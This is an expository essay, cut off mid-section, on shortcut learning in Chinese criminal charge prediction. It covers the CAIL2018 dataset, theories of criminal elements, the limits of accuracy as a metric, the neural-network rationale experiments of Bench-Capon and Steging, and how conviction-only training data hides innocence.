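# Shortcut learning in legal judgment prediction: testing whether charge classifiers apply the elements of an offence

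## What a charge classifier does and what the law asks of it

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from a text about the case. The decision may be the charge, the article of law that applies, the length of the sentence or, in a civil dispute, the winner. Charge prediction is the part of this task that names the offence. A program takes a description of what the defendant did and outputs a label such as *theft*, *fraud* or *intentional injury*. Most of the research uses Chinese criminal judgments, which courts publish in large numbers and in a standard format. The programs' predictions match the courts' decisions most of the time, but this does not show whether the programs use anything like legal reasoning. Answering that question requires some understanding of how the programs work and how a criminal court decides that conduct is a crime.

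### The task and the data

An, Huang and colleagues (2022) define the task formally in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*. The input is the fact description, a sequence of words x = {x₁, …, xₙ}, and the program must pick the appropriate charge y from a fixed set Y. A trained classifier turns the words into numbers, uses them to compute a score for each charge, and returns the charge with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal weights so that the charge the court chose scores higher. The program receives no definition of an offence such as theft. It learns from a great many fact descriptions paired with charges, and it can use any regularity that connects the two.

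The pairs come from judgments. The standard collection is CAIL2018, named after the 2018 Chinese AI and Law challenge. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built it from 5,730,302 criminal documents on China Judgments Online, the website where the Supreme People's Court publishes decisions. A Chinese judgment has separate parts for the facts, the court's view and the result. They took the facts as input and used regular expressions (search patterns for fixed wording) to extract the charge, the law articles and the prison term from the result. One sample entry, for a defendant called Hu, lists the charge as intentional injury, the law article as Article 234 and the prison term as 12 months.

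They then kept only judgments in cases with a single defendant, and only charges and articles that occurred at least 30 times, which excluded offences such as insulting the national flag. They also removed the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law, reasoning that these do not relate to particular charges. That left 2,676,075 cases, 202 charges and 183 articles. The ten most common charges make up 79.0% of the cases and the ten rarest 0.12%.

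The automatic labelling and the filter on defendants both have drawbacks. *Through the MUD* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2024) notes that automatic extraction lets in some wrong labels. It also presents a collection of cases with several defendants, on which Lawformer, a language model for Chinese legal text, was 48.3% accurate, compared with 86.1% on CAIL2018. The two collections differ in other ways too, so the number of defendants may not explain the whole gap.

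*Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) traces judgment prediction back to statistical work from 1957 on right-to-counsel cases in the United States Supreme Court. Later systems extracted words and phrases and fed them to a standard learning algorithm. By 2018 most entrants in the competition used neural networks, which learn their own numerical representation of a text. Several designs from that period recur in later tests: a BiLSTM, which processes the text in both directions; TopJudge, which predicts charge, article and prison term together; and FewShot, which predicts ten hand-chosen legal attributes along with the charge. The next models, such as BERT and Lawformer, learn from large amounts of unlabelled text before they are trained on charges. Large language models came after these. They take the facts and an instruction and write the charge as text. Developers can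 also fine-tune them on legal data or have them retrieve statutes first (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Guilt*). A trained classifier can only return a label from its list, whereas a language model can in principle write any answer, including that no crime took place.

### The four elements, with theft as the example

To convict, a criminal court must establish that each condition of the offence, which lawyers call an element, is present. The dominant Chinese account of these elements, the Four Elements Theory, came from Soviet criminal law and sorts them into four categories. All four must be present together for there to be a crime.

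| Element | What it covers | In theft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person or organisation that commits the act and can bear criminal liability | A person aged 16 or over |
| Object | The interest that criminal law protects and the act harms | Public or private property |
| Conduct | The act, its result and the causal link between them | Stealing a large amount, or stealing repeatedly |
| Mental state | Intent or negligence, and for some offences a particular purpose | Intent, with the purpose of illegal possession |

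The right-hand column follows An and colleagues and shortens the statute. Article 264, in the translation of the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), also covers burglary and stealing or pickpocketing with a weapon, with no minimum amount. More important here, the article does not mention a purpose of illegal possession. That requirement comes from legal doctrine, so a program given the exact text of Article 264 would still lack the condition that decides the next example.

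Suppose a man of thirty on a bus slides a wallet with a large sum in it out of a sleeping passenger's bag, gets off and keeps it. This is theft because he is old enough to be criminally liable, the money belongs to the passenger, and he took it meaning to keep it.

If he instead takes the wallet because somebody else has been eyeing it, and means to hand it back when she wakes, his hand makes the same movement, but it is no longer theft because he has no purpose of illegal possession. An and colleagues describe a similar case in which the wallet slips out of B's pocket just before B leaves the bus. A picks it up, gets off to return it and cannot find B, and the police arrest A on suspicion of theft. They conclude that three elements are present and only the mental state is missing. The conduct element is also arguable, since Article 270 deals separately with people who take a forgotten object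 and refuse to return it. But A did not refuse to return the wallet, so A is innocent on either view.

A taker who does intend to steal may still not be liable because of age. Under Article 17 of the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), full criminal liability starts at 16, and people aged 14 and 15 are liable only for a short list of grave offences, including intentional homicide, rape, arson and robbery. Theft is not on the list, so a fifteen-year-old who slips the wallet out of the bag bears no criminal liability, while one who takes it by violence is liable for robbery. The age threshold depends on the charge, so a program cannot apply a single threshold to every case. The National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2023)* (2023), which includes the December 2023 changes, keeps these ages.

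In each variant nearly all the vocabulary of the story stays put: bus, bag, wallet, police. A few words carry the legal difference.

### Three stages, and the place of self-defence

The main rival to the Four Elements Theory is a German-derived theory under which the judge asks three questions in a fixed order. According to Jiao Xupeng (焦旭鹏, 2023), in *犯罪论体系的评价标准* ("Criteria for evaluating theories of crime"), the judge first asks whether the outward conduct matches the type of act that the offence describes. If it does, the judge asks whether the act was unlawful, which it is unless some justification applies. If the act was unlawful, the judge asks about culpability, meaning whether this particular person can be blamed.

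Zhang and colleagues give an example for each stage. In the first, a defendant fells 3 cubic metres of timber without a licence where the offence starts at 10, so the conduct does not match the offence. In the second, a man under attack with a knife injures his attacker, which is a matter of justification. In the third, a thief who takes a handbag from a shop is under 16 and so is not culpable. A Chinese legal language model named an offence in all three. Contrary to the statute, their list of people who lack culpability also includes anyone who is deaf, mute or blind. Under Article 19, offenders who are blind, or both deaf and mute, are still guilty, though the court may reduce or waive their punishment.

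Both theories give the same results in the wallet example. The fifteen-year-old escapes liability at the third stage. Jiao notes that later German theorists moved intent from culpability into the description of the offence, so the man who means to return the wallet escapes liability at the third stage in earlier versions of the theory and at the first in later ones.

The two theories treat self-defence differently. Under Article 20, a person who harms an attacker to stop a present unlawful attack is not liable, provided the defence does not obviously exceed the necessary limit. Even killing the attacker does not count as excessive if the attack is a violent crime that seriously endangers personal safety. Suppose a woman stabs a man as he tries to murder her. In the three-stage theory, her act matches the description of intentional injury, but she is cleared at the second stage. In the four-element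 theory, every element seems to be met even though she is innocent: she is an adult, she has injured somebody's body, her act caused the injury, and she knew that it would.

Textbooks in the four-element tradition usually handle self-defence outside the four elements, under a separate heading for grounds that exclude a crime. Chen Wei and Zheng Zifei (陈 and 郑) argue that this heading is unnecessary because self-defence, properly understood, meets none of the four elements, so the ordinary analysis already leads to acquittal. The defender goes free on either view. But a program that uses the four elements as a checklist could apply all four correctly, in their everyday sense, and still label people who defended themselves as guilty. The framework of An and colleagues has no separate check for self-defence.

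The order of the questions can also affect the charge. Jiao discusses a 2003 case in which Zhao and several companions, armed with knives, chased a man called Ma, who jumped into a river and drowned. The court began with the group's intent to injure, then considered the chase and the death, and convicted them of intentional injury causing death. Jiao argues that a judge who had looked at the conduct first would have noticed that chasing a man does not injure him, and would have arrived at negligently causing death. Jiao concedes that a four-element analysis could reach the same result, but objects that the theory does not require a judge to start with the conduct. Whether or not Jiao is right, a dataset that takes its labels from judgments would record this case as intentional injury.

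The best-known defender of the four elements was the late Gao Mingxuan, who helped to draft China's first Criminal Law. Gao held that the scheme is easy to use and follows the way people discover crimes. They first find a body or notice a missing purse, then learn how it happened, who did it, and what that person was thinking. Chen Xingliang is the leading advocate of the three stages, arguing that their fixed order guards against mistakes. Zhang Mingkai combines the first two stages into one, though Jiao thinks this changes little in practice. Sun (孫), in *現代中国の犯罪体系の行方* ("The future of theories of crime in modern China"), counts Li Hong among those who would keep the traditional scheme and Zhou Guangquan among those who would improve it.

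The computer scientists disagree about which theory Chinese courts follow. An and colleagues write that nearly all criminal judges use the four elements, while Zhang and colleagues list China with Germany and Japan as applying the three stages. The first account fits better with Jiao, who reports that the four elements are the established doctrine, that the three stages are a rival theory popular with younger scholars, and that the court in the river case reasoned from the four elements.

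### The presumption of innocence as a demand on software

In a criminal trial, the defendant is presumed innocent until proven guilty. An and colleagues argue that a charge classifier should likewise assume innocence unless the facts meet every requirement of a charge. To do so, it needs "innocent" as a possible answer, which the 202 labels of CAIL2018 do not include. It should give that answer both when the facts rule an element out, as when the passenger runs after B with the wallet, and when they fail to establish one, as when nothing in the description bears on what the passenger intended.

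An ordinary classifier, by contrast, returns the charge with the highest score, so it always returns a charge, however thin the facts. The CAIL2018 labels also exclude 102 articles that the builders removed, including Articles 17 to 21, which contain the rules on age, mental illness, self-defence and necessity.

The law's requirements are less clear for justifications. Many legal systems place some or all of the burden of proving self-defence on the defendant. Liu Xiaomin (刘), in *正当防卫证明责任分配规则的体系性分析* ("A systematic analysis of the burden of proof in self-defence"), finds that the Chinese rule is inconsistent and attributes this to the unsettled relation between self-defence and the four elements. It is therefore unclear what a program should answer when a description mentions a fight but not who started it.

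### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the data but that the decision should not depend on. For example, a program trained to recognise cows from photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass can do well by detecting grass. If it does this, it will miss a cow on a beach and may report one in an empty meadow. In charge prediction, the law requires the decision to depend on the elements of the offence and the absence of a justification.

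An and colleagues found a legal example in misappropriation of funds. They explain that the conduct element requires the defendant to have held the money for more than three months and not returned it before the investigation began, so in most case files a statement that the defendant did not repay the money describes part of the crime. But in one case, the defendant, B, misappropriated 140,000 yuan and did not repay it *after being investigated*. The crime was already complete by then, so the statement has no bearing on any element. Lawformer, after training on charges, associated the phrase with the conduct element regardless of context.

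B is presumably still guilty, and a classifier that relied on the phrase would name the right charge. Shortcuts typically give the right answer in cases like this, which is why training doesn't remove them. The shortcut would harm someone like an employee who borrowed from the company with its permission and is late repaying, whose file contains the same phrase but describes no crime.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

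Researchers usually report two scores. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the program's charge matches the court's. Macro-F1 gives every charge equal weight, however rare it is. Zhong and colleagues set out the calculation. For charge *i*, let TP be the number of cases that the program rightly gives that charge, FP the number it wrongly gives it, and FN the number of cases with that charge that it misses. Then

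precision: Pᵢ = TP / (TP + FP)

recall: Rᵢ = TP / (TP + FN)

F1: Fᵢ = 2PᵢRᵢ / (Pᵢ + Rᵢ)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of Fᵢ over all the charges.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, 90 are theft and 10 are robbery. Program A labels every case as theft. Program B labels 82 of the thefts correctly and the other 8 as robbery. It labels 8 of the robberies correctly and the other 2 as theft.

| | Accuracy | F1 for theft | F1 for robbery | Macro-F1 |
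|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 90% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Program B | 90% | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Accuracy cannot tell the two apart, although A has never once identified a robbery.

Such gaps occur in practice. In the first experiments on CAIL2018, Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network that reached 97.6% accuracy on charges. Its macro-recall, the average of Rᵢ over the charges, was only 21.4%, so for a typical charge it missed most of the cases. A simpler method based on word frequencies had lower accuracy, 94.0%, but a macro-recall of 56.2%. On a version of the dataset with some innocent cases added, An and colleagues found that TopJudge and FewShot had almost equal accuracy, 82.7% and 82.9%, but macro-F1 scores of 60.6% and 71.7%. Lawformer scored highest on both measures, with 91.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 83.8%.

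Macro-F1 is therefore a better measure than accuracy of how a program handles rare offences. But both scores only compare the program's answer with the court's, and neither measures which facts produced that answer. A classifier can score well on both and still predict the same charge after an element of the offence is removed from the facts, as An and colleagues found.

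## Why high accuracy does not show that the legal rule was learned

Nobody can write down the complete rule that Chinese courts followed in 2.7 million judgments, so it is hard to check whether a classifier learned it. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this problem by inventing the rule himself. To find out whether a neural network could learn a legal rule from decided cases alone, he had a program generate claims and decide them by his rule, trained networks on the results, and then examined what they had learned.

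### An invented benefit with six conditions

The fictional benefit pays pensioners' expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet six conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age: 60 for a woman, 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
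5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The age and distance conditions are the hardest to learn because the effect of one fact depends on another. Sex matters only between 60 and 65, and living 70 miles away qualifies one claimant and disqualifies another. Criminal law has similar conditions. In China, for example, the age of criminal liability varies with the charge.

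Bench-Capon trained neural networks on 2,400 claims, half of them valid. Each claim consisted of 64 values, 12 for relevant facts and 52 for irrelevant ones. For each condition that a valid claim must meet, a program generated 200 invalid claims that were certain to fail it and filled in the other facts at random. The networks had one, two or three hidden layers, which are the layers of computation between input and output. On 2,000 new claims of the same kind, they were 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% accurate, respectively.

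He then tested the conditions separately. For age, he created claims that met the other five conditions and varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for men and for women. The networks with one and two hidden layers accepted all of these claims, regardless of age or sex. In the network with three hidden layers, age had some effect on the output, but the network accepted people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. For distance, all three networks gave an output close to 1, meaning "entitled", whatever the distance and the type of patient.

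### How four conditions can give 99% accuracy

The explanation is that a claim that fails one condition usually fails others too. Suppose a network knows only the spouse condition and assumes that claimants meet the other five. It catches the 200 claims that the program built to fail that condition. In the other 1,000 invalid claims the program chose the claimant's relationship at random, so about 500 of them also come from someone who is not the spouse, and the network catches those as well. That makes 700 of 1,200. Each further condition halves what remains of the claims aimed at conditions the network does not know. With *k* conditions known, the number of invalid claims it misses is

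missed = 200 × (6 − *k*) / 2ᵏ

It never rejects a valid claim, because a valid claim meets every condition that it knows.

| Conditions known | Invalid claims caught (of 1,200) | Accuracy on all 2,400 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 99.0% |

Bench-Capon gives the last figure as 98.95%, which is about the accuracy his networks achieved. To check the explanation, he tested them on a set of claims in which each invalid one failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%.

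He then retrained the networks on 1,200 valid claims and 1,200 that each failed a single condition. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The other two reached 97.91% and 98.08% on single-failure claims, and they had learned a better rule. Their qualifying ages for men and women now differed by the correct five years, but they accepted women from 45 and men from 50, fifteen years too early. They also took account of distance, but at 40 miles they accepted the spouses of both in-patients and out-patients, when only in-patients' spouses qualify.

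The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on the original test claims both before and after retraining, even though retraining had greatly changed its rule. Bench-Capon concludes that accuracy does not indicate whether the rule is sound.

He also concludes that only someone who already knows the rule can see the fault. He found it because he knew there was an age condition to vary. The network's internal weights did not show that sex mattered more than some of the irrelevant facts. He also trained a network in reverse, with the outcome as input and the facts as output, to see which facts went with entitlement. Ten of the twelve relevant facts ranked near the top, but two irrelevant ones ranked above sex. Distance and patient type were missing; either can take any value in a valid claim, as long as the combination is right. An investigator who did not know the rule could easily have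 mistaken the four conditions the network had learned for the whole law.

The repair also requires knowing the legal conditions, because it involves generating claims that each fail exactly one of them. Learning from cases was supposed to make legal analysis unnecessary, so this requirement removes much of its appeal. This is less of a problem in criminal law, because lawyers know the elements of theft and can write test cases for each.

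### The replication in 2021

Bench-Capon used small networks and a small training set, so better methods and more data might have removed the fault. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with current software, using training sets of 2,400 and 50,000 claims, and averaged the results over 50 runs. It also turned his checks into two test sets of 40,000 claims each, one in which only the age condition could fail and one in which only the distance condition could. It compares these sets to unit tests, which check one component of a program at a time.

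The table gives the average accuracy of the networks with one hidden layer. "Mixed" claims are the kind Bench-Capon originally used, in which an invalid claim may fail several conditions. An invalid "single" claim fails exactly one condition.

| Training claims | Mixed | Single | Only age can fail | Only distance can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
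| 2,400 single | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 single | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

Exactly half the claims in the distance test are valid, so a program that accepted every claim would score 50%, about the same as the 50.05% in the first row. In the age test, 57.5% of the claims are invalid, so a program that rejected every claim would have been more accurate than the network.

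Twenty times as much mixed data raised ordinary accuracy to 99.8% but left the two difficult conditions mostly unlearned. Both can be true because of how the program generates claims. Some conditions are harder for a random claimant to meet than the even chance that Bench-Capon's arithmetic assumes. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij and colleagues including Bench-Capon, lists the range of values for each fact. With those ranges, a random claimant has a 6 in 32 chance of meeting the contributions condition and about a 30% chance of meeting the capital condition. A claim built to fail on age or distance therefore passes the other four conditions only about 1.4% of the time (0.1875 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5), and a program that applied only those four would be about 99.8% accurate. On single-failure claims the same program would score 83.3%, close to the 81% to 83% that the networks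 reached. The extra data seems mainly to have perfected the networks' handling of the four easier conditions.

Training on single-failure claims helped much more. With 50,000 of them, the networks switched from refusal to acceptance at the right ages, 60 and 65. With only 2,400, the networks still improved, but their ordinary accuracy fell by almost three percentage points and they got about one in seven cases wrong on each of the difficult conditions. A developer who used ordinary accuracy to choose between the networks trained on the two small sets would have picked the one with the worse rule.

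Steging and colleagues also tested a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant facts. The networks scored at least 97.7% on every test, regardless of the kind of training data. Networks of this type can therefore represent both conditions, and they failed on the full benefit largely because they could fit the training claims without learning both.

### Dutch tort law

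The third domain was real law, Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code, which set out when a person must repair damage. The duty has five conditions, including that the act was unlawful and that it is imputable to the person. An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault, or from a cause for which the person is answerable under the law or common opinion. Imputability is the nearest counterpart here to the mental element of a crime. Steging and colleagues reduced the articles to ten yes-or-no facts, which give 1,024 possible cases. There is a duty to repair in 112 of them.

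Networks trained on 5,000 cases, enough to cover every possibility, made almost no mistakes. Networks trained on 500 cases were 98.2% to 99.0% accurate on the ordinary test, but 91.2% to 94.4% accurate on a test where only imputability could fail. A program that never checked imputability would score 87.5% on that second test, because the duty exists in 112 of its 128 cases.

The paper concludes that the networks wrongly imposed the duty in 87.5% of the cases without imputability. This does not fit its own accuracy figures, which imply about 7 to 11 errors in the 16 such cases, or 45% to 70%. Even the lower figure means the networks missed nearly half the cases in which the person was not answerable for the act. The cause is probably the same as in the benefit experiment. Of the 912 possible cases with no duty, only 16 lack imputability and nothing else. A training set with 250 no-duty cases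 would therefore contain about four of them, so learning the condition would have reduced the training error very little.

### Later work on detecting and repairing the fault

Explanation tools can miss a misapplied condition, so they do not replace special test cases. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, tests two common tools, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. For the network trained on 2,400 mixed claims, SHAP showed that conditions were being neglected, because sex and patient type were missing from the list of important facts and distance ranked with the irrelevant ones. For the network trained on 50,000 mixed claims, SHAP rated distance and patient type as important, but the network got only 64% of the distance test right, so it was using the relevant facts incorrectly. Similarly, a list of a charge classifier's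 important words can include the words about intent even if the classifier uses them incorrectly.

Methods other than neural networks can have the same fault. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* reviews several that researchers tried on the benefit data. One of them, HeRo, produced explicit, readable rules that were highly accurate but left out the contributions condition. The most successful method used an expert's explanations of why particular cases had come out wrong. After six explanations, its rules were nearly right, with a slightly inaccurate distance threshold.

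Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, tested the repair under conditions closer to legal practice. They used a model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, in which 32 yes-or-no factors determine five issues and all five must be true for a violation. They scored the networks by the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. After ordinary training on 5,000 artificial cases, the networks scored 99.5 overall but 93.1 and 94.9 on tests of the two most complex issues. Training on cases in which each non-violation failed on a single issue raised these two scores to 98.3 and 99.1 and slightly raised the overall score. The benefit was greatest when training data was scarce. It persisted when facts were missing and when some facts were wrong,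 up to about 30% of them on the ordinary test.

Steging and colleagues concede that when the whole rule is available, as it was here, a program that applied it would do better than any of these networks. With real cases, the hard part is often getting from a written account to the 32 answers, a step their experiments did not include.

The group has since applied the same idea to language models. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) generated puzzles about witnesses. In the simplest, Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, and the model must decide whether to believe that the train is late. A program can make any number of these puzzles, at any length, and the correct answer follows from their structure. GPT-4o-mini got 54.4% of the simpler type right, while always answering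 "yes" would have scored 52%. Larger models of the time also made mistakes. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them, so the scores are little guide to current systems, but the method can still test new models because the program can generate new puzzles each time.

### Artificial cases and real case texts

These experiments show that a classifier can be 99% accurate while ignoring a condition on which the legal outcome depends. The experimenter can establish this by knowing the whole rule and controlling every other condition. However, the experiments cannot show how often charge classifiers do this, because that depends on which conditions fail together in real cases.

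Bench-Capon considered whether real benefit claims would resemble his mixed or his single-failure data. People probably claim only if they have some chance of qualifying, so invalid claims should fail narrowly and on only one or two conditions, which would make the right rule easier to learn. He did not think the argument conclusive, because it depends on claimants understanding the conditions. Prosecutors presumably select cases in a similar way, and they do understand the elements of an offence. But CAIL2018 has no label for innocence, so a classifier gets no examples of people who are innocent of theft only because they lacked intent. It can learn about intent only where intent separates one charge from another.

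Real outcomes can also be as lopsided as the 90 thefts and 10 robberies in the earlier example. Bex, a professor of data science and the judiciary at Tilburg University, points out that more than 90% of the criminal cases that courts decide end in conviction. Steging, Renooij and Verheij show in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning* that F1 can then mislead as badly as accuracy. On 14,910 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, a program that always answers "violation" has an accuracy of 81.55%, a Matthews coefficient of zero, and an F1 score for violations of 89.83%, which is higher than the best published result they cite, 88.3%.

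Real judgments also contain far more shortcuts than the artificial claims did. Their wording is connected to the outcome in many ways, partly because courts publish the text after they have decided, whereas Bench-Capon's 52 irrelevant facts were random numbers with no connection to the outcome. But a language model may need fewer examples to learn a condition than these small networks did, because it has already been trained on a great deal of text about law and they had no prior training.

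Without a complete rule to generate the answers, researchers have to bring in legal judgement some other way. One way is to grade the reasons a system gives. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three senior law students compared language models' written reasoning on 22 human rights cases with the court's own, separately from whether the predicted decision was right. This catches bad legal arguments, but a model can write a sound argument for an answer it reached another way. Dedicated test sets avoid that problem because they measure only whether the answer changes when it should. For criminal charges, someone with legal training has to build them by hand, changing one element in the facts of a real case and leaving the others in place.

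## Checking the training data for missing cases and giveaway wording

Writing test cases by hand takes a lawyer's time, so it makes sense to check the training data first. In Bench-Capon's experiment, the conditions the networks learned depended on how his program generated the invalid claims. With criminal judgments, the police, prosecutors and courts decide what goes into the data. They leave out nearly everyone who turned out not to be guilty, and the officials who describe everyone else had already concluded that those people were guilty.

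### Cases that never reach a judgment

In China, the police send finished investigations to prosecutors, who decide whether to indict. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the grounds for not indicting: the evidence is insufficient, the conduct is not a crime or the law excludes liability, or the prosecutors accept that there was a crime but waive punishment.

The Supreme People's Procuratorate, which heads the prosecution service, gives examples in its *Work Report* (2026). In one, an unlicensed motorcyclist called Hu knocked a woman down. Chen, a passer-by, thought Hu might flee, took the motorcycle key and gave it to the woman. Hu then attacked Chen, who broke one of Hu's ribs while resisting. The police sent the case to prosecutors in Zhejiang as intentional injury. In October 2025 the prosecutors found that Chen had acted in self-defence and did not indict.

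The other example concerned evidence. After robbers killed a mother and daughter in 2009, the police asked to arrest Zhao, who had confessed. Prosecutors in Gansu refused because the confession was inconsistent and two bloodstains at the scene came from neither Zhao nor the victims. Fifteen years later, a DNA match led the police to two other people, whom a court has since convicted. No court ever tried Chen or Zhao, so neither appears as a defendant in any collection of judgments.

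In 2025 prosecutors indicted 1,403,545 people and declined to indict 347,103, about one in five. Most of those they declined to indict were probably not innocent. Minor offences accounted for 85.2% of the people whose cases prosecutors concluded that year, according to Shan Ge's report on the prosecutors' annual white paper (单, 2026), and one would expect prosecutors to waive punishment for minor offences. The work report does not break down the 347,103 by ground, but Cao (2023) reports in *Judicial authorities elaborate on efforts to prevent miscarriages of justice* that from 2018 to 2022 prosecutors dropped cases against about 211,000 people for insufficient evidence alone.

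Courts acquit very few of the defendants who go on to trial. Dui Hua's *China's 2022 Acquittal Rate Lowest in Two Decades* (2023), using figures from the official China Law Yearbook, reports that courts acquitted 631 of 1,431,585 defendants in 2022, or 0.044%. The rate was 0.647% in 2003, fell below 0.1% in 2010 and stayed there through 2022. Caixin's *Why So Few People Are Found Not Guilty in China* (2025) reports that 418 people were acquitted or found not criminally liable in public prosecutions in 2024, 0.03% of the total.

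China Justice Observer's *Acquittal Rate Stands at 0.058% in China (2018- 2023)* (2023) gives a slightly higher figure by dividing 4,772 acquittals by 8,273,000 people prosecuted. But 2,097 of those acquittals came in private prosecutions, which victims bring themselves, while the 8,273,000 includes only people the state prosecuted. The remaining 2,675 acquittals give a rate of 0.032%. For each of them, prosecutors had dropped about 79 people for lack of evidence, so most of the filtering happens before trial.

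The Supreme People's Court's *Work Report* (2026) gives the most recent count, 294 acquittals in 2025. That is fewer than the 339 people whom prosecutors alone decided not to arrest or indict that year on grounds of self-defence. The courts also let prosecutors withdraw charges against 1,235 people. Even if every withdrawal counted as an acquittal, the total would be only about 0.11% of the number indicted that year.

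Sources disagree about why the acquittal rate is so low. The court credits reforms that made trials and evidence more central. The legal experts in Caixin's account blame cautious courts and the practice of evaluating prosecutors by their conviction rates, and Dui Hua describes an unspoken practice in which weak evidence leads to a withdrawn indictment or a lighter sentence. The label "guilty" in a dataset is nearly always correct if the court is right, but if its critics are right, some defendants labelled guilty were never proved to be so, and a classifier learns from their files as if they had been.

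Datasets also miss cases because courts do not publish every judgment. Chinese courts concluded 36.2 million cases of all kinds in 2025 and posted 10.98 million judgments online. It is unclear how this affects the mix of criminal cases, but any dataset built from the website reflects the courts' selection.

### What a classifier learns from convictions alone

Let *x* be the fact description, *y* the charge, and *C* = 1 the event that the court convicts. The probability that a person with file *x* is convicted of charge *y* has two factors:

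P(y, C = 1 | x) = P(C = 1 | x) × P(y | x, C = 1)

The first factor is the chance of any conviction at all. The second is the chance of this charge, given that there is a conviction. Every entry in a dataset such as CAIL2018 comes from the second situation. Training typically minimises the average of −log q(y | x), where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the charge the court chose. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the minimum lies at

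q(y | x) = P(y | x, C = 1)

and P(C = 1 | x) has dropped out.

Two towns could have different conviction rates but produce identical training data. In the first, the police refer 1,000 people to prosecutors with case files that read alike, and the court convicts them all, 900 of theft and 100 of robbery. In the second, the police refer 2,000 people whose files read the same as those in the first town. The prosecutors drop 1,000 of the cases, and the court convicts 900 people of theft and 100 of robbery. A classifier trained on either town's 1,000 judgments will give theft a probability of 90%, although the chance of conviction is 100% in the first town and 50% in the second. More judgments from the second town would not help, because dropped cases never produce judgments.

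The same reasoning applies to single elements. Let *a* = 1 mean that some element is present, and suppose that it is present in every training case because nobody is convicted without it. Then

P(y | a = 1, C = 1) = P(y | C = 1)

Knowing that the element is present does not narrow down the charge. A classifier that ignores the element can reach the same training error as one that checks it, and the training data contain no case with *a* = 0 from which to learn what should happen when the element is missing. Adult age, for example, does not distinguish theft from fraud or arson, because an adult can commit any offence.

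Because the age limit is lower for grave offences, a fifteen-year-old can appear in the data as a robber but not, if the courts apply the law correctly, as a thief. A classifier might learn this pattern, which would make it more likely to predict robbery for the fifteen-year-old who slid the wallet out of the bag, even though he is not liable at all. But the classifier may not receive his age. Lu and colleagues, for instance, store the suspect's personal details in a separate field from the facts, and many charge classifiers receive only the facts.

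A classifier is more likely to learn elements that vary from charge to charge, as intent sometimes does. For example, whether the harm was to property or to a body can help it separate theft from intentional injury.

Facts that suggest a justification may mislead a classifier. Some people convicted of intentional injury were attacked first and then went beyond what the law allows in defence, and their judgments mention the first attack. A classifier could learn to treat being attacked as a sign of intentional injury, because that is the charge when such cases end in conviction. Chen's story, with its chase, struggle and broken rib, uses the same vocabulary as those cases.

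This argument covers only what a model learns from the convictions it is trained on. A language model's earlier training text probably included the rule on age and many discussions of self-defence. Further training on convictions does not reward the model for using this information, but does not necessarily erase it. Researchers have to test whether the model uses it.

### How well a system scores by always convicting

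A system that convicted everybody would be wrong about 631 of the 1,431,585 defendants in the 2022 figures. The table compares it with a hypothetical system that recognises half of the acquittals and wrongly acquits 1% of the people the court convicted.

| | Always convicts | Recognises half the acquittals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.96% | 98.98% |
| Acquitted people it calls guilty | 100% | 50% |
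| Convicted people it calls not guilty | 0% | 1% |
| Macro-F1, guilty and not guilty | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Accuracy is higher for the system that cannot acquit. Macro-F1, which helped with rare charges, hardly differs between the two systems, because the other system wrongly clears 1% of guilty people. That is more than 14,000 people, far more than the 315 or so it correctly acquits. Only the two error rates in the middle rows show the difference between the systems, and they need to be reported separately.

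Acquittal is also an imperfect measure of innocence, and a test set drawn from trials would still leave out people like Chen. For these reasons, some researchers now add cases of innocent people to their tests, and Lu and colleagues collected decisions made by prosecutors instead of trial decisions.

### How a fact description gives away the decision

Missing cases affect what a classifier can learn about innocence, and the wording of the remaining cases may let it predict the outcome without using the facts. Outcome leakage is wording in the input that reveals a decision already made. Judgments are an obvious source of it because courts write them after deciding the case.

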